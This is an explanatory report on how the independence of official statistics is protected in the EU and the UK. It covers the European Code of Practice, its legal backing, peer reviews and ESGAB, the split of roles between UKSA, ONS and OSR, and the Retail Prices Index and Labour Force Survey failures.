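Until 1997 European statistics rested mainly on "gentlemen's agreements" between Eurostat and the national statistical offices. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Ensuring the Professional Independence of European Statistics*, cites a 1992 study that found only half of the countries had legal provisions on independence. O'Hanlon used to head Ireland's Central Statistics Office, and his March 2026 talk to the International Statistical Institute is both a history and a criticism of the European rules. The first European law on statistics, in 1997, treated independence as an aspect of impartiality and dealt mostly with methods. Doubts then arose about important economic data in some countries, and the officials reviewing the law decided to write a code to go with it.

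A committee of the heads of the national offices and Eurostat adopted the Code in 2005. It revised the Code in 2011 and 2017, according to the Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *Code of practice of European Statistics*. The first of the Code's 16 principles is professional independence. Unlike the UN principles, Principle 1 names the bodies from which statisticians should be independent. Its eight indicators describe what a reviewer should expect to find.

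Indicator 1.4 matters most. It gives the head of a national statistical office "sole responsibility" for choosing methods and standards, and for deciding what each release contains and when it comes out. UN Principle 2 requires professional reasons for a decision, which a minister could claim to have. The European indicator is much more precise because it specifies who decides, so even a minister with an excellent technical argument cannot make the decision. It also covers suppression, because removing a table from a release changes its content.

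The word "sole" raises the question of whether a chief statistician must also get the agreement of colleagues or a board. O'Hanlon considers the Greek courts' reading of the indicator incorrect. The indicator also does not prevent the chief statistician from choosing the lowest of three estimates. It protects the decision from outsiders, while other parts of the Code, such as those on sound methods, are meant to ensure that the decision is a good one.

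Indicator 1.6 requires offices to keep statistical releases "clearly distinguished and issued separately from political/policy statements". For example, a ministry should not publish its crime figures inside a press notice in which the minister takes credit for them. Keeping the two separate lets readers tell which statements come from the statisticians. The indicator doesn't stop the minister from seeing the figures beforehand and preparing a statement to release at the same time. The Code deals with pre-release access under its principle on impartiality, and permits it if the office limits it and makes the arrangement public.

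Indicator 1.8 requires governments to recruit and appoint the chief statistician through a transparent procedure "based on professional criteria only". The law must specify the grounds for dismissal, which cannot compromise professional or scientific independence. A European government that dismissed its chief statistician over a weak employment figure, as President Trump did in 2025, would clearly breach this. But a government could instead wait for the term to end and appoint someone else, or make the job unpleasant enough that the chief statistician resigns. O'Hanlon therefore wants someone to monitor appointments and dismissals and to ask for an explanation when chief statisticians leave early or change often.

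The indicator also allows politicians to make the appointment, as they do in many countries. Professional criteria narrow the choice, but if several candidates qualify, a minister can still choose the one who seems least likely to cause trouble.

The remaining five indicators support these three:

- 1.1 requires the law to specify the independence of the national office and Eurostat. Other producers, such as ministries, need only have theirs "assured".
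- 1.2 requires the head to have enough rank to reach senior policymakers, and to be of the highest professional calibre. O'Hanlon notes that a head who is also a top civil servant can find the two roles in conflict.
- 1.3 makes the head responsible for seeing that the office works independently.
- 1.5 requires offices to publish their work programmes and report on progress. If a survey disappears from the programme, outsiders can ask why.
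- 1.7 expects offices to comment publicly on statistical issues, including misuse, "as far as considered suitable". This goes further than the UN's right to comment, though the qualification leaves a cautious office plenty of room.

The Code is weakest in ministries, where producers and policy users work most closely together, because several of its indicators apply to statisticians there only "where appropriate". This is a large exception in a decentralised system. O'Hanlon reports that in some of these bodies a line manager who is not a statistician may have the final say on statistical questions, and that statistical releases are not always kept separate from policy statements.

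### How the code became law

The Code is not legally binding on its own, but the EU has gradually written its main protections into law. Regulation 223/2009 made professional independence a legal principle and defined it much as EU law does today. But the final clause weakened the definition considerably by making it apply "without prejudice to institutional settings", which included national rules on institutions and budgets, and definitions of statistical needs.

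Suppose a national law made the statistical office a department of the finance ministry and required its head to report to a senior official there. If that official pressed the head to delay a release, the government could argue that the reporting line was an institutional setting, which the EU definition did not affect. It could make a similar argument about a threat to the office's budget. The reference to statistical needs was easier to defend, because users should have a say in what an office measures. But the clause grouped this reasonable exception with two much more dangerous ones, and the regulation contained no further measures to make independence work in practice.

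The financial crisis changed governments' minds. EU countries had begun to supervise each other's budgets more closely, and *European statistics*, from the Latvian Presidency of the Council of the EU, cited this supervision as a reason for needing credible data and credible institutions to produce it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2015/759* (2015) amended the 2009 law and removed the "without prejudice" clause from the definition.

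The 2015 law also turned much of Principle 1 into legal rights and duties. The head of a national office now has sole responsibility for methods, content and timing, and may neither seek nor take instructions from a government or any other body. The rule on appointment and dismissal also became law, and it covers transfers to another post, which are a less visible way to remove someone. Heads may also comment publicly on how much money their office receives. These rules try to protect an office's decisions without moving it out of a ministry, so they rely on operational separation where a country has not chosen structural separation.

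According to EU Monitor's *COM(2015)125* (2015), the Council, where national governments sit, limited the change by confining the decision-making powers of national statistical office heads mainly to matters within their own institutions. The head of a national office coordinates the other producers of European statistics and checks quality across the system, but cannot decide a ministry's methods. In return, the Council extended the protection of professional independence to the statistical heads of those other producers.

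The regulation applies only to "European statistics", the ones the EU needs for its own work, such as those on inflation and public debt. A government could put pressure on the producers of a purely national figure, such as hospital waiting times, without breaking the regulation, though national law might still forbid it.

The second amendment, Regulation 2024/3018, took effect in December 2024 and is mainly about data. The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation (EC) 223/2009 on European statistics* (2025) explains that the amendment secures statisticians' continuing access to data held by businesses and public administrations. The 2015 amendment had already strengthened access to administrative records, as Statistics Poland's *Amendment of Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 on European statistics* (2026) notes. Together, the two amendments weaken the argument that statisticians must work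 inside a ministry to get its records. They may also give private companies more influence, since an office that relies on a firm's data every month has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

EU regulations apply directly in every member state, and the European Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking one. The Council can also fine a euro-area government for misreporting its deficit or debt. Court action can work against a defective statistical law, which anyone can read, but it is of little use against a private phone call from a minister's adviser, which leaves no evidence unless the statistician reports it.

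### Peer reviews and ESGAB

Other statisticians do most of the checking. In a peer review, the national office first assesses itself against the Code. A team of outside experts, most of them current or former statisticians from other countries, then visits for about a week and interviews staff, users and other producers. The team publishes a report with recommendations, the office draws up a plan in response, and Eurostat monitors its progress. Three rounds have taken place, the first beginning in 2006 and the latest ending in 2023.

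The reviewers know the work well enough to recognise a weak explanation, and a critical report can help a chief statistician who wants the government to change the law. But they cannot order changes, and several years pass between visits. They may also be reviewed later by the same colleagues they are assessing. Much of what they would need to find is hard to see in a week, particularly self-censorship, which produces no complaint.

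The European Statistical Governance Advisory Board (ESGAB) monitors the system between rounds. The EU set it up in 2008, and its seven members report each year to the European Parliament and the Council on how Eurostat and the European system as a whole apply the Code. Its expertise and its independence from the producers make it the closest thing the EU has to a statistics regulator, but its role is still far more limited. ESGAB does not accredit statistics, cannot overturn a method or a dismissal, and cannot instruct a national government.

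The Parliament and the Council choose ESGAB's members, so the board also depends on political bodies for its existence. In May 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) appointed Joakim Stymne "as a matter of urgency", five months after his predecessor's second and final term had expired. There is no sign that the delay was deliberate, but neglect can easily weaken a board this small.

The 2015 law invited member states to create national bodies to protect professional independence but did not require them to.

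### O'Hanlon's criticisms and the coming revision

O'Hanlon thinks the EU has made considerable, if slow, progress. He mainly faults its institutions for doing too little when the rules came under attack. He argues that Eurostat and the International Monetary Fund failed to challenge the Greek authorities vigorously in public over the prosecution of Georgiou, and that European statistical bodies treated the case as an internal judicial matter. Nobody contested the courts' reading of indicator 1.4 on behalf of the European system, even after the case ended. Georgiou had to rely on international fundraising and lawyers who worked for free.

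In 2015 the heads of Europe's statistical offices signed a public statement on professional independence and on statistics in Greece, which the European Statistical System published. The statement is evidence that they didn't ignore the matter, but it doesn't answer O'Hanlon's more specific charge, because the conviction came two years later. Courts also need protection from political interference, and an EU body that criticised a trial in progress would have exposed itself to the same accusation of interference that it was making. That reason for silence became much weaker once the case was over.

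He proposes that governments pay the legal costs of statisticians defending their professional decisions. He also wants national and European governance bodies to have the money and authority to open investigations and comment in public, with the European body free to look into events in any single country. Such a body would be closer to a real statistics regulator, though it would still lack the power to reverse a decision. Covering legal costs would be cheaper and may matter as much. A chief statistician who has sole responsibility for a figure is also solely liable for it, and the threat of years in court could influence their decisions even if no minister ever contacts them.

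O'Hanlon also argues that professional independence is "binary", with no room for compromise. This works as a rule for individual decisions, since either the statistician chose the method or someone else did. It describes institutions less well, because an office may have full control of its methods but no control of its budget, and the Code's phrase "where appropriate" allows different degrees of protection for different producers.

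At an event for the Code's twentieth anniversary in November 2025, Eurostat's director-general, Mariana Kotzeva, urged statisticians to prepare for an "upcoming revision" of the Code, according to Eurostat's *European Statistics Code of Practice*. One panel discussed how the Code should reflect artificial intelligence and new data sources. Two sessions dealt with professional independence, but Eurostat's account does not mention any plan to strengthen Principle 1 or give ESGAB more power.

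Countries outside the EU have even less to rely on. O'Hanlon notes that the UN Economic Commission for Europe's model statistical law for Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia does not include the sole responsibility found in indicator 1.4. Many of those countries once had centrally planned economies, and the UN wrote its principles with such countries in mind.

### The two texts compared

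| | UN Fundamental Principles | European Statistics Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Agencies decide on professional grounds | The head of the office alone decides |
| Releases | Impartial publication, with no rule on timing | The head alone decides content and timing, and keeps releases apart from political statements |
| The chief statistician's post | No rule | Professional criteria for appointment, and grounds for dismissal set out in law |
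| Comment on misuse | A right | Expected, as far as the office thinks suitable |
| Individual records | Statistical use only | Statistical use only, under a separate principle |
| Protection from whom | No one named | Policy, regulatory and administrative bodies, and private companies |
| Legal force | None | None for the Code itself, but EU law contains much of Principle 1 and applies it to European statistics |
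| Who checks | No regular inspection; an advisory board gives guidance | Peer reviewers, Eurostat and ESGAB |
| Who can compel a government | Only its own country's institutions | The EU's Court of Justice, where a government has broken an EU regulation |

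## How does the UK separate producing statistics from regulating them?

Unlike the EU, the UK has a full statistics regulator, OSR, though it shares a legal body with ONS. *Independent Review of the UK Statistics Authority by Professor Denise Lievesley CBE* (2024) called this combination unusual and reported that it concerned some users of statistics. Parliament created the shared body in 2007. Most of the barriers between ONS and OSR came later, and the law requires only a few of them.

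### One body with two jobs

The UK first tried a separate watchdog, the Statistics Commission, which ran from June 2000 to March 2008. It investigated public concerns about official statistics and gave advice, according to the UK Statistics Authority (UKSA). The Office for National Statistics (ONS) still answered to ministers during those years. The *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* removed ONS from their control and made one new body responsible for both producing statistics and overseeing them. The Act calls this body the Statistics Board, but it is known as UKSA.

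The Board's objective is to promote and safeguard official statistics that "serve the public good", whether they come from ONS or a ministry. It must write a code of practice, assess statistics against it and monitor how producers work. It may also produce statistics itself, and must publish one, the Retail Prices Index, every month.

UKSA reports to the UK Parliament and the three devolved legislatures, not to a minister. In the House of Commons, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee (PACAC) examines UKSA's work. The Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates the government, sponsors UKSA but seems unsure how far this role goes. Its *Government Response to the independent review of the UK Statistics Authority* (2024) describes UKSA as accountable to Parliament "through Cabinet Office Ministers" in one place and "directly" in another.

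The Minister for the Cabinet Office also has an emergency power to give the Board directions if the minister believes it has seriously failed in its duties, and can take over its functions if it doesn't comply. The minister has to put the directions in writing, publish them and lay them before Parliament, so an attempt to use this power to get a lower inflation figure would be hard to hide.

Under the Act, the National Statistician is both chief executive of the Board and head of the office that produces its statistics. The National Statistician may not decide what the code contains or whether statistics comply with it, and may not take part in assessing the Board's own statistics. The non-executive members choose a separate Head of Assessment, who advises the Board on compliance and may not help to produce statistics. The Act lets the Board reuse information from one part of its work in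 another, except what it learns in assessments. This should give a ministry some assurance that its answers to the assessors won't end up with ONS.

### How ONS and OSR moved apart

The Act required an executive office for producing statistics, which is ONS, but none for regulating them. At first the regulators were UKSA's "Monitoring and Assessment" function. They became OSR in 2016, after the economist Charles Bean reviewed the country's economic statistics, and the change made them much more visible. UKSA changed the process for setting OSR's budget in 2019. In 2020 the head of OSR became a second Accounting Officer, an official who answers personally for how an organisation spends public money.

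The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Statement on OSR's separation from ONS* sets out the present arrangements. Few of them have any basis in the Act:

| | Present arrangement | What the 2007 Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements on accreditation | A Regulation Committee of four non-executive Board members and the head of OSR approves them | ONS staff may not take part, but the Act does not mention the committee |
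| Reporting lines | The head of OSR reports to the Chair of UKSA | Nothing; the National Statistician is chief executive of the whole body |
| Budget | The head of OSR proposes it, the Regulation Committee reviews it and the Board approves it | Nothing |
| Staff | Nobody at OSR reports to anyone at ONS | People who produce a statistic should not advise on its assessment, "so far as practicable" |
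| Press statements | The head of OSR or the head's own team signs them off | Nothing |
| Evidence to Parliament | The head of OSR decides whether to give it and what it contains | Nothing |

ONS staff may not attend Regulation Committee meetings, though on very rare occasions they give the committee information beforehand, as staff from other producers sometimes do. The Chair and the head of OSR meet regularly without the National Statistician, and ONS staff never present OSR's work to the Board. OSR invites comments on its work programme, but ONS has no more say in it than any other producer.

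OSR's head, Ed Humpherson, also deals with Parliament directly. He wrote to PACAC's chair in June about the progress and risks that OSR had found across the statistical system, including at ONS (Humpherson, 2026, *OSR State of the Statistical System Report*).

Because so little of this is in the Act, the Board could reverse much of it without asking Parliament. Lievesley recommended amending the law to include OSR's separate reporting line and its own Accounting Officer. The Cabinet Office agreed in principle but said this was not a priority and left it to the next Parliament. The version of the Act in force in June 2026 still had the original arrangements.

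Current practice seems inconsistent with the law in one respect. The Act bars the Board from delegating decisions on whether statistics comply with the code. But the Office for Statistics Regulation's March 2026 guide, *Suspension and cancellation of accreditation*, describes this responsibility as delegated to OSR, whose head approves or rejects requests to remove accreditation. This keeps the decisions more separate from ONS than leaving them to the full Board would, so it probably serves the Act's purpose better than following the Act's wording would.

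### What ONS and OSR still share

The same Board oversees ONS and OSR, and its three executive members include the National Statistician. The Board approves OSR's budget, so the rule that ONS executives have no role in setting it works only if those on the Board stand aside from the decision. UKSA's finance director then releases the money. OSR's staff work from UKSA's offices, and its annual report is an annex to the UK Statistics Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), which also covers ONS.

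The Chair is in the most difficult position, because they manage the head of OSR and also lead the body responsible for ONS. A severe verdict on ONS therefore reflects badly on the Chair too, which may discourage criticism. But the Chair can also press ONS from inside to fix problems that OSR finds, which the head of a separate regulator could not do.

Ministers influence both offices through appointments. The Minister for the Cabinet Office appoints all the Board's non-executive members except the Chair, whom the monarch appoints. Some of these members sit on the Regulation Committee. The non-executives together choose the Head of Assessment, so the minister appoints most of the people who select the regulator. The minister can dismiss these appointees only on limited grounds, such as misconduct or long absence, but decides whether to reappoint them when their terms end, after five years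 at most.

Slow appointments can also weaken the system. On 8 September, the Cabinet Office announced that André Loranger would become National Statistician, a post Emma Rourke had left in December 2025 (*André Loranger appointed as new United Kingdom National Statistician*, 2026). A month earlier, the Royal Statistical Society (2026), the professional body for UK statisticians, had urged the minister responsible to hurry. The UK Statistics Authority also had only an interim chair, Penny Young, and did not invite applications for the permanent post until 28 October.

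The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) is much smaller than the Office for National Statistics (ONS). OSR has around 50 staff and a budget of £4 million for 2026/27, including an extra £0.6 million from the Board, according to its annual report for 2025/26. ONS had more than 5,000 staff, including its field force, when Lievesley reviewed it. OSR lists doubts about its ability to act independently as one of its main risks, and it plans to write a framework for impartiality and independence in 2026/27. Some critics want Parliament to split the UK Statistics Authority (UKSA) in two.

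### The code and accreditation

OSR judges statistics against the Code of Practice for Statistics, which has three pillars. Trustworthiness is about the people and organisations behind a figure, for example whether they are free from political pressure and publish when they said they would. Quality is about data and methods. Value is about whether the figure helps people with the questions they have. A statistic has to meet all three, because an honest office can still publish a poor estimate, or an excellent one that is of no use to anyone.

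The code also gives OSR control over the larger ONS on a small matter, release times. The standard time is 9:30am, and producers that want another time have to ask the head of OSR. ONS has permission to release its economic statistics at 7:00am. OSR had asked ONS to report on its plans for this arrangement by the end of 2025. In its reply, *James Benford to Ed Humpherson*, ONS said it would review release times before the end of 2026, after improving its website.

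Accreditation normally starts with a request from the producer's side. For example, NHS England asked for an assessment of its cancer waiting times statistics after new treatment standards changed the figures. OSR set four requirements, including publishing more about quality and methods and presenting the figures better. It accredited the statistics in December 2025, once NHS England had met the requirements.

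The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) can also review statistics it has already accredited. In 2025/26 it completed a compliance review of the Consumer Prices Index, a lighter check than a full assessment, and left the accreditation in place. But OSR reports a growing number of statistics that it has not reviewed for some time, and it is testing a tool for deciding which to review first.

After a serious breach of the code, OSR suspends the accreditation if the producer can fix the problems within 12 months and otherwise cancels it. Either way, the producer must remove the "accredited" badge from the statistics but can usually keep publishing them. Old figures can lose their accreditation too. In February 2026, OSR suspended the accreditation of Scottish breast cancer screening statistics because of faults in the data going back to 2015/16.

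In 2025/26, OSR removed accreditation from 23 sets of statistics, newly accredited five and restored accreditation to two. The 23 included ONS's Wealth and Assets Survey, which measures household finances. OSR found that falling response rates and a lack of investment had damaged the survey. It suspended the accreditation in June 2025, at ONS's request, and set five requirements for regaining it.

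Producers cannot remove the badge themselves, but they can ask OSR to do it. Humpherson (2026), in *Ed Humpherson to Andrea Prophet*, agreed to one such request in November, for statistics on adult social care in England. These requests are encouraging, but they also suggest that OSR, with 50 staff, depends heavily on producers to report problems. Removing the badge is a much less useful warning if the producer decides when it happens.

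Some problems affect many statistics at once, so OSR also carries out systemic reviews. It began one on ONS's economic statistics in July 2024 and published the final report in November 2025. The review raised serious concerns about data quality and how openly ONS set its priorities. OSR set urgent requirements and asked for quarterly progress reports, to which it has replied publicly. Another review dealt with the difficulty of comparing figures from England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. No single producer could have solved this problem, because four governments run the services that generate the data.

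### A complaint about defence spending

OSR and UKSA also intervene when politicians misuse figures. OSR considered 167 cases in 2025/26 and closed half of them within 22 days. It launched the latest version of the code in October 2025, adding standards for how public bodies communicate statistics. For example, a ministry that quotes a figure should make its source clear.

On 29 May 2026 the Wales Office, the UK ministry for Wales, published a post on X about defence spending. James Cartlidge, the shadow defence secretary, objected to claims by the Wales Office and by Keir Starmer, who became Prime Minister in 2024, that the government was delivering a £270 billion "increase" over the parliament. The UK spends more than £60 billion a year on defence, so £270 billion is roughly four years of total spending, and an increase of that size over the parliament would have nearly doubled the budget.

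Cartlidge complained to Penny Young, the interim chair of UKSA, on 3 June. The Office for Statistics Regulation lists Young's reply under 5 August in its correspondence. Two days later, *Stats watchdog* (Markson, 2026) reported that UKSA had found the claims, and similar ones by the Ministry of Defence, "incorrect and misleading". Cartlidge now had an authoritative ruling he could quote.

But the ruling came nine weeks after the complaint, long after most people who saw the claims would have moved on. UKSA also had no power to make the ministries delete or correct anything. Such an intervention causes a politician some embarrassment, and the threat of it may make press officers more careful.

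UKSA also writes to opposition politicians. The Office for National Statistics' *FOI reference* (2026) concerns a letter that Young sent to the Conservative politician Kemi Badenoch on 6 May, a week after she made a statement in Parliament about how many people claim Universal Credit. A member of the public asked who had complained, and in particular whether it was a minister. Who complained matters less than whether the figure was wrong, but the question shows why a body that corrects politicians needs to look independent of them. The request about the Chair's letter also went through ONS, which suggests that the statistics producer and UKSA are not fully separate.

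OSR's interventions sometimes lead to corrections. Before the May 2026 elections, it got the Scottish National Party to correct a figure on greenhouse gas emissions in its manifesto. OSR also wrote privately to several parties. Private letters may persuade people who would defend themselves if criticised in public, but voters don't learn that a figure was wrong.

OSR has had some success in changing how government routinely uses statistics, as well as in dealing with individual claims. In November 2025 it reported that government departments still did not routinely publish the figures behind their public statements. Number 10, the Prime Minister's office, has since introduced training for its political advisers and created the post of Chief Analyst.

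### What OSR cannot do

OSR cannot fine a producer, order a correction, block a release or choose a method. The 2007 Act requires producers of accredited statistics to follow the code, but it also provides that "no action shall lie" if they don't, so nobody can take them to court. The most severe formal penalty is the loss of accreditation. The producer loses some prestige, but the statistic can continue without accreditation, as the Retail Prices Index has.

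OSR also cannot insist on a full assessment of statistics that have never had accreditation. UKSA can notify a minister that an assessment would be appropriate, and the minister may refuse but must give Parliament the reasons. Similar rules apply to the National Statistician for ONS's own figures. Whoever requests an assessment cannot withdraw the request, and the producer must supply any information the assessors reasonably need.

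These limits have advantages. A regulator that could order changes to the inflation figure would share responsibility for it, and so have the same reason as ONS to defend it. Fines would also make little sense, because the money would come out of the budget for making statistics. Publicity works well against producers who care about their reputation among other statisticians, but less well against a politician who gains more from repeating a false figure than from admitting the mistake.

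### Who sees the figures first?

The Act bars the code from covering pre-release access, which lets ministers or officials see finished statistics before the public does. Cabinet Office ministers set the rules on this access for the UK government's statistics, and ministers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set them for their own. The UK Statistics Authority (UKSA) treats these rules as part of the code when it assesses statistics, according to its *Pre-release access*. Because politicians wrote these rules, a ministry can comply fully with the code even when its minister sees the figures early.

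The rules allow early access but do not require it, so the Office for National Statistics (ONS) could end it without a new law. In June 2017 John Pullinger, then the National Statistician, decided to end it from 1 July in all but exceptional circumstances. Research Professional News' *ONS to stop giving ministers preferential access to official data* (2017) reported that the decision followed suspicious market movements before releases, and that Pullinger thought early access was undermining trust. The National Statistician decides on any exception, and ONS publishes the details.

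Other departments and the devolved governments kept the practice, and three lists from 2026 give an idea of its range:

- The *Pre-release access list* (2026) for figures that came out in August gives 24 hours' access to the Prime Minister, a special adviser on communications and several press and policy staff.
- *Pre release access* (2026) gives Ministry of Justice ministers up to five days with a study of people on probation who need treatment for addiction.
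- The *Pre-release access list for vocational and other qualifications quarterly* (2026) gives up to 24 hours to the media staff of Ofqual, the exams regulator, and to public relations staff at two exam boards. These statistics have OSR's accreditation.

Scotland has tightened its law slightly. Since 2021, new Scottish rules cannot normally allow early access to figures on GDP or retail sales, and can allow no more than one working day for other economic statistics. There are still exceptions for public bodies that need the figures to make their own publications accurate.

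Lievesley was surprised that early access had continued outside ONS, described it as out of step with good practice abroad, and recommended that every department follow ONS in ending it. The Cabinet Office disagreed, arguing that early access gives departments time for "a considered policy and media response". It said it had robust ways of dealing with breaches and no plans to change the rules.

Ministers need to understand a figure before they talk about it, but they could read it when everyone else does and comment an hour or two later, as the Chancellor normally has to with ONS's inflation and GDP figures. The Royal Statistical Society objects to early access because the public then gets the statistic and the government's interpretation together and may suspect that ministers control both.

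In August 2026 the Society also pointed out to the government that the Ministerial Code tells ministers to "be mindful" of the statistical code. The Society quoted the statistical code as allowing early access only for people who work on the statistics or need them for operational purposes. This is a weak legal argument, because the Act makes the ministers' own rules part of the statistical code. It is stronger as an appeal to ministers to give up early access, which no law requires them to keep.

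Earlier ministers had told the Society that the government would review the practice internally, but the Society had heard nothing about the result. The housing ministry's *Statistics release policy* (MHCLG, 2026), published on 27 August, still provides for early access, on the grounds that ministers need to be able to comment or act on statistics in areas for which they are "democratically responsible".

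ONS may loosen its own rule slightly. Benford wrote that the ONS review of release times would also consider bringing back "pre-release" briefings to help people report the figures accurately and immediately. These briefings seem meant for journalists rather than ministers, but they would again let some people see market-sensitive figures before others.

### Applying the code voluntarily

Charities, companies and other bodies outside government can choose to apply the code's three pillars to their own figures and use OSR's self-evaluation tool to check how well they meet them. They cannot get accreditation this way, because the Act reserves it for official statistics. Nobody regularly checks whether they follow the code, so voluntary adoption shows what an organisation intends but is weak evidence that it meets the code's standards.

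An outside body can go further if ministers name it in an order as a producer of official statistics. Skills for Care, which collects data on England's adult social care workforce, voluntarily adopted the three pillars in 2022, and a government order made it an official producer in 2023. OSR then assessed its report on staff in councils' social services departments and accredited it in February 2025. Natalie Fleming, who leads an analysis team there, credits the process with changing how the wider organisation works, including its research with users. In August 2026 Skills for Care asked OSR to assess another series, on filled posts in social care.

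The Act also allows UKSA to provide "quality assessment" of statistics to anyone, in the UK or abroad, but it gives this work to the office that produces statistics, not to the regulators. An outside body that used this service would get help from ONS's side of the organisation, without the protections that apply to OSR's judgements.

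## Has the UK arrangement worked, and should it be split in two?

Two failures have shaped the argument over the UK Statistics Authority (UKSA). The Retail Prices Index (RPI) overstates inflation, and although UKSA has admitted for more than a decade that the index is flawed, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) still compiles it with the same formula. The Labour Force Survey (LFS), which supplies the unemployment rate, lost so many respondents that ONS withdrew the survey's employment figures in October 2023. Critics cite both cases as reasons for Parliament to split UKSA into a producer and a separate regulator. But UKSA's regulators had publicly criticised both statistics, and the problems persisted for years, so the case for a split depends largely on whether a separate regulator could have made someone act sooner.

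### The Retail Prices Index

The RPI goes wrong in the way it averages price changes. Suppose a shirt costs £10 and a coat £20 one January, and a year later the shirt costs £20 and the coat £10. For many goods the RPI takes the plain average of the changes, known as the Carli formula. The shirt's price has doubled and the coat's has halved, so the average is (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25, a rise of 25%. If both prices return to their original levels the following January, the formula gives another rise of 25%. The index is then 56% higher (1.25 × 1.25 = 1.5625), though both prices are the same as at the start. The CPI mostly uses a geometric mean, which in this example is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, so it shows no change in either year.

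Real prices rarely swing like this, so the real error is far smaller, but it grows as price changes become more varied. Clothing prices vary a great deal because of sales and fashions. In 2010 ONS gave its price collectors more freedom to match a garment that had left the shop with a similar new one. It had good reason to, because clothes had often dropped out of the sample at sale prices and the index then missed the return to full price. But the change made the recorded clothing prices more varied, and because the RPI used the Carli formula to average them, its measured inflation rose by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year.

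Nothing suggests that a minister wanted this, but it moved a lot of money. An extra 0.3 points a year makes a payment that follows the RPI about 3% higher after ten years. Holders of index-linked gilts, government bonds whose payments rise with the RPI, gained at taxpayers' expense. In 2019 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee put their gain at about £1 billion a year. Pensioners whose schemes follow the RPI also gained, and their former employers paid. Rail passengers and graduates with student loans lost, because the government used the RPI to set many fares and the interest on the loans, while raising most benefits by the lower CPI. The Lords committee called this "index shopping".

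Jil Matheson, then the National Statistician, consulted on correcting the formula in 2012. Most respondents wanted no change. In January 2013 she concluded that the formula fell short of international standards but left it unchanged because users valued a continuous series. UKSA then removed the RPI's status as a National Statistic, the older name for an accredited official statistic. For the next six years it discouraged people from using the index and did not try to fix it. The Lords committee thought this arguably put UKSA in breach of its legal duty to safeguard official statistics.

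UKSA changed its mind in March 2019. It asked the Chancellor to let the RPI end eventually and, in the meantime, to let ONS calculate it using the CPIH's methods. Under the 2007 Act, UKSA must consult the Bank of England before changing the RPI's coverage or basic calculation, and it needs the Chancellor's consent if the Bank considers the change fundamental and materially harmful to holders of certain older gilts. Sajid Javid, then Chancellor, refused in 2019 to end the index. His successor, Rishi Sunak, announced in November 2020 that he would not consent to the new methods while any of those gilts were outstanding. UKSA plans to introduce the methods in February 2030, twenty years after the clothing change. Trustees of the BT, Ford and Marks & Spencer pension schemes, whose funds hold RPI-linked assets, challenged the plan in court and lost in 2022.

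The Chancellor's veto gives a policy user power over a method, which Principle 1 of the European code does not allow. Contrary to the usual fear, though, Sunak's refusal protected investors more than the Treasury, because a lower RPI would have cut the interest bill on the government's own bonds. The long delay had also made the decision harder. Anyone who bought index-linked gilts after 2010 paid a price that allowed for the higher RPI, so a correction would take money from people who never had a windfall.

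A separate regulator could not have overridden the Chancellor, but it might have shortened the six years in which UKSA did not ask for the Chancellor's approval to change the RPI formula. The Board that had withdrawn the RPI's status was also responsible for the decision to leave the formula alone, so its regulators were badly placed to criticise that decision year after year, as a regulator with its own board could have done.

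### The proposal to split UKSA

In July 2019 PACAC called UKSA's dual role "misconceived". The committee treated the RPI as evidence of a wider failure of governance, as Research Live's *House of Commons committee recommends statistics body restructure* reported. It argued that producing and regulating statistics in one organisation had compromised UKSA's ability to ensure that statistics serve the public good. In a statement on WiredGov, the committee called for two bodies, with a regulator able to "monitor and challenge all official statistics". It also thought UKSA was not independent enough of the government, particularly the Treasury.

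Splitting UKSA would have addressed only one of these two complaints, because the Chancellor would have kept the veto over the RPI unless Parliament also amended that part of the Act.

As a second-best option, the committee said that UKSA should separate its two roles by other means if Parliament could not find time for a new law soon. UKSA replied that new legislation was unnecessary, but it did something close to this by strengthening the internal barriers between ONS and OSR. A later chair of PACAC found those steps sufficient. That settled the argument for a few years, though a future Board could undo most of the changes.

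Lievesley returned to the question in her 2024 review. She heard complaints of "cosiness" between ONS and OSR but found no tangible evidence of a conflict of interest that UKSA could not manage. Robert Chote, then UKSA's chair, later told MPs that she had attended the Regulation Committee, which oversees OSR's judgements. Watching one committee is a modest test, since people behave well in front of a reviewer. The LFS is a better test because OSR had to decide over several years how hard to criticise ONS's most troubled survey.

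### How the Labour Force Survey failed

The LFS asks people at a sample of addresses whether they have a job or are looking for one, and returns to each household every three months until it has interviewed them five times. Nobody has to take part. If those who refuse resembled those who answer, a low response rate would only make the results less precise. When the two groups differ, the survey has a bias equal to

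(1 − *r*) × (*A* − *B*)

where *r* is the response rate, *A* is the unemployment rate among those who answer and *B* is the rate among those who don't. Suppose *A* is 4% and *B* is 5%. With a response rate of 38%, the survey's figure is 0.62 percentage points too low. With 16%, it is 0.84 points too low. Sampling error also grows by about half if the number of addresses stays the same.

Statisticians correct for this by weighting. If young men answer only a quarter as often as everyone else, each one who answers counts four times. This removes the bias as long as the young men who answer are like the ones who don't, which statisticians have no easy way to check. As fewer people respond, a few people represent a whole group, and the estimates vary more from month to month.

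In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) of 1 July, Ed Humpherson, the head of OSR, said that the LFS response rate was 38% when OSR first published its concern in March 2020. He said it was about 16% by the time weighting could no longer make up for the missing responses. During that period, the pandemic forced ONS to switch from doorstep to telephone interviews. ONS adjusted its weights, added extra sample (the "covid boost") and began work on an online replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey. It withdrew the boost in July 2023, and by October it could not produce reliable employment figures. Chote recalled that the shortage of men aged 18 to 24 was the clearest sign of trouble.

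| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | OSR | Published its concern about falling response rates |
| About 2021 | UKSA Board | Discussed the decline, Chote believed, though he had not yet joined |
| July 2023 | OSR | Questioned in public whether ONS could go on relying on weighting |
| July 2023 | ONS | Withdrew the boost; the Board did not know |
| September 2023 | UKSA Board | Recorded in its minutes that it had not known how far response had recently fallen |
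| October 2023 | ONS | Withdrew the employment figures; OSR removed their accreditation soon afterwards |
| From late 2023 | Outside users | Began to see the problem; the Bank of England relied more on other evidence about jobs |

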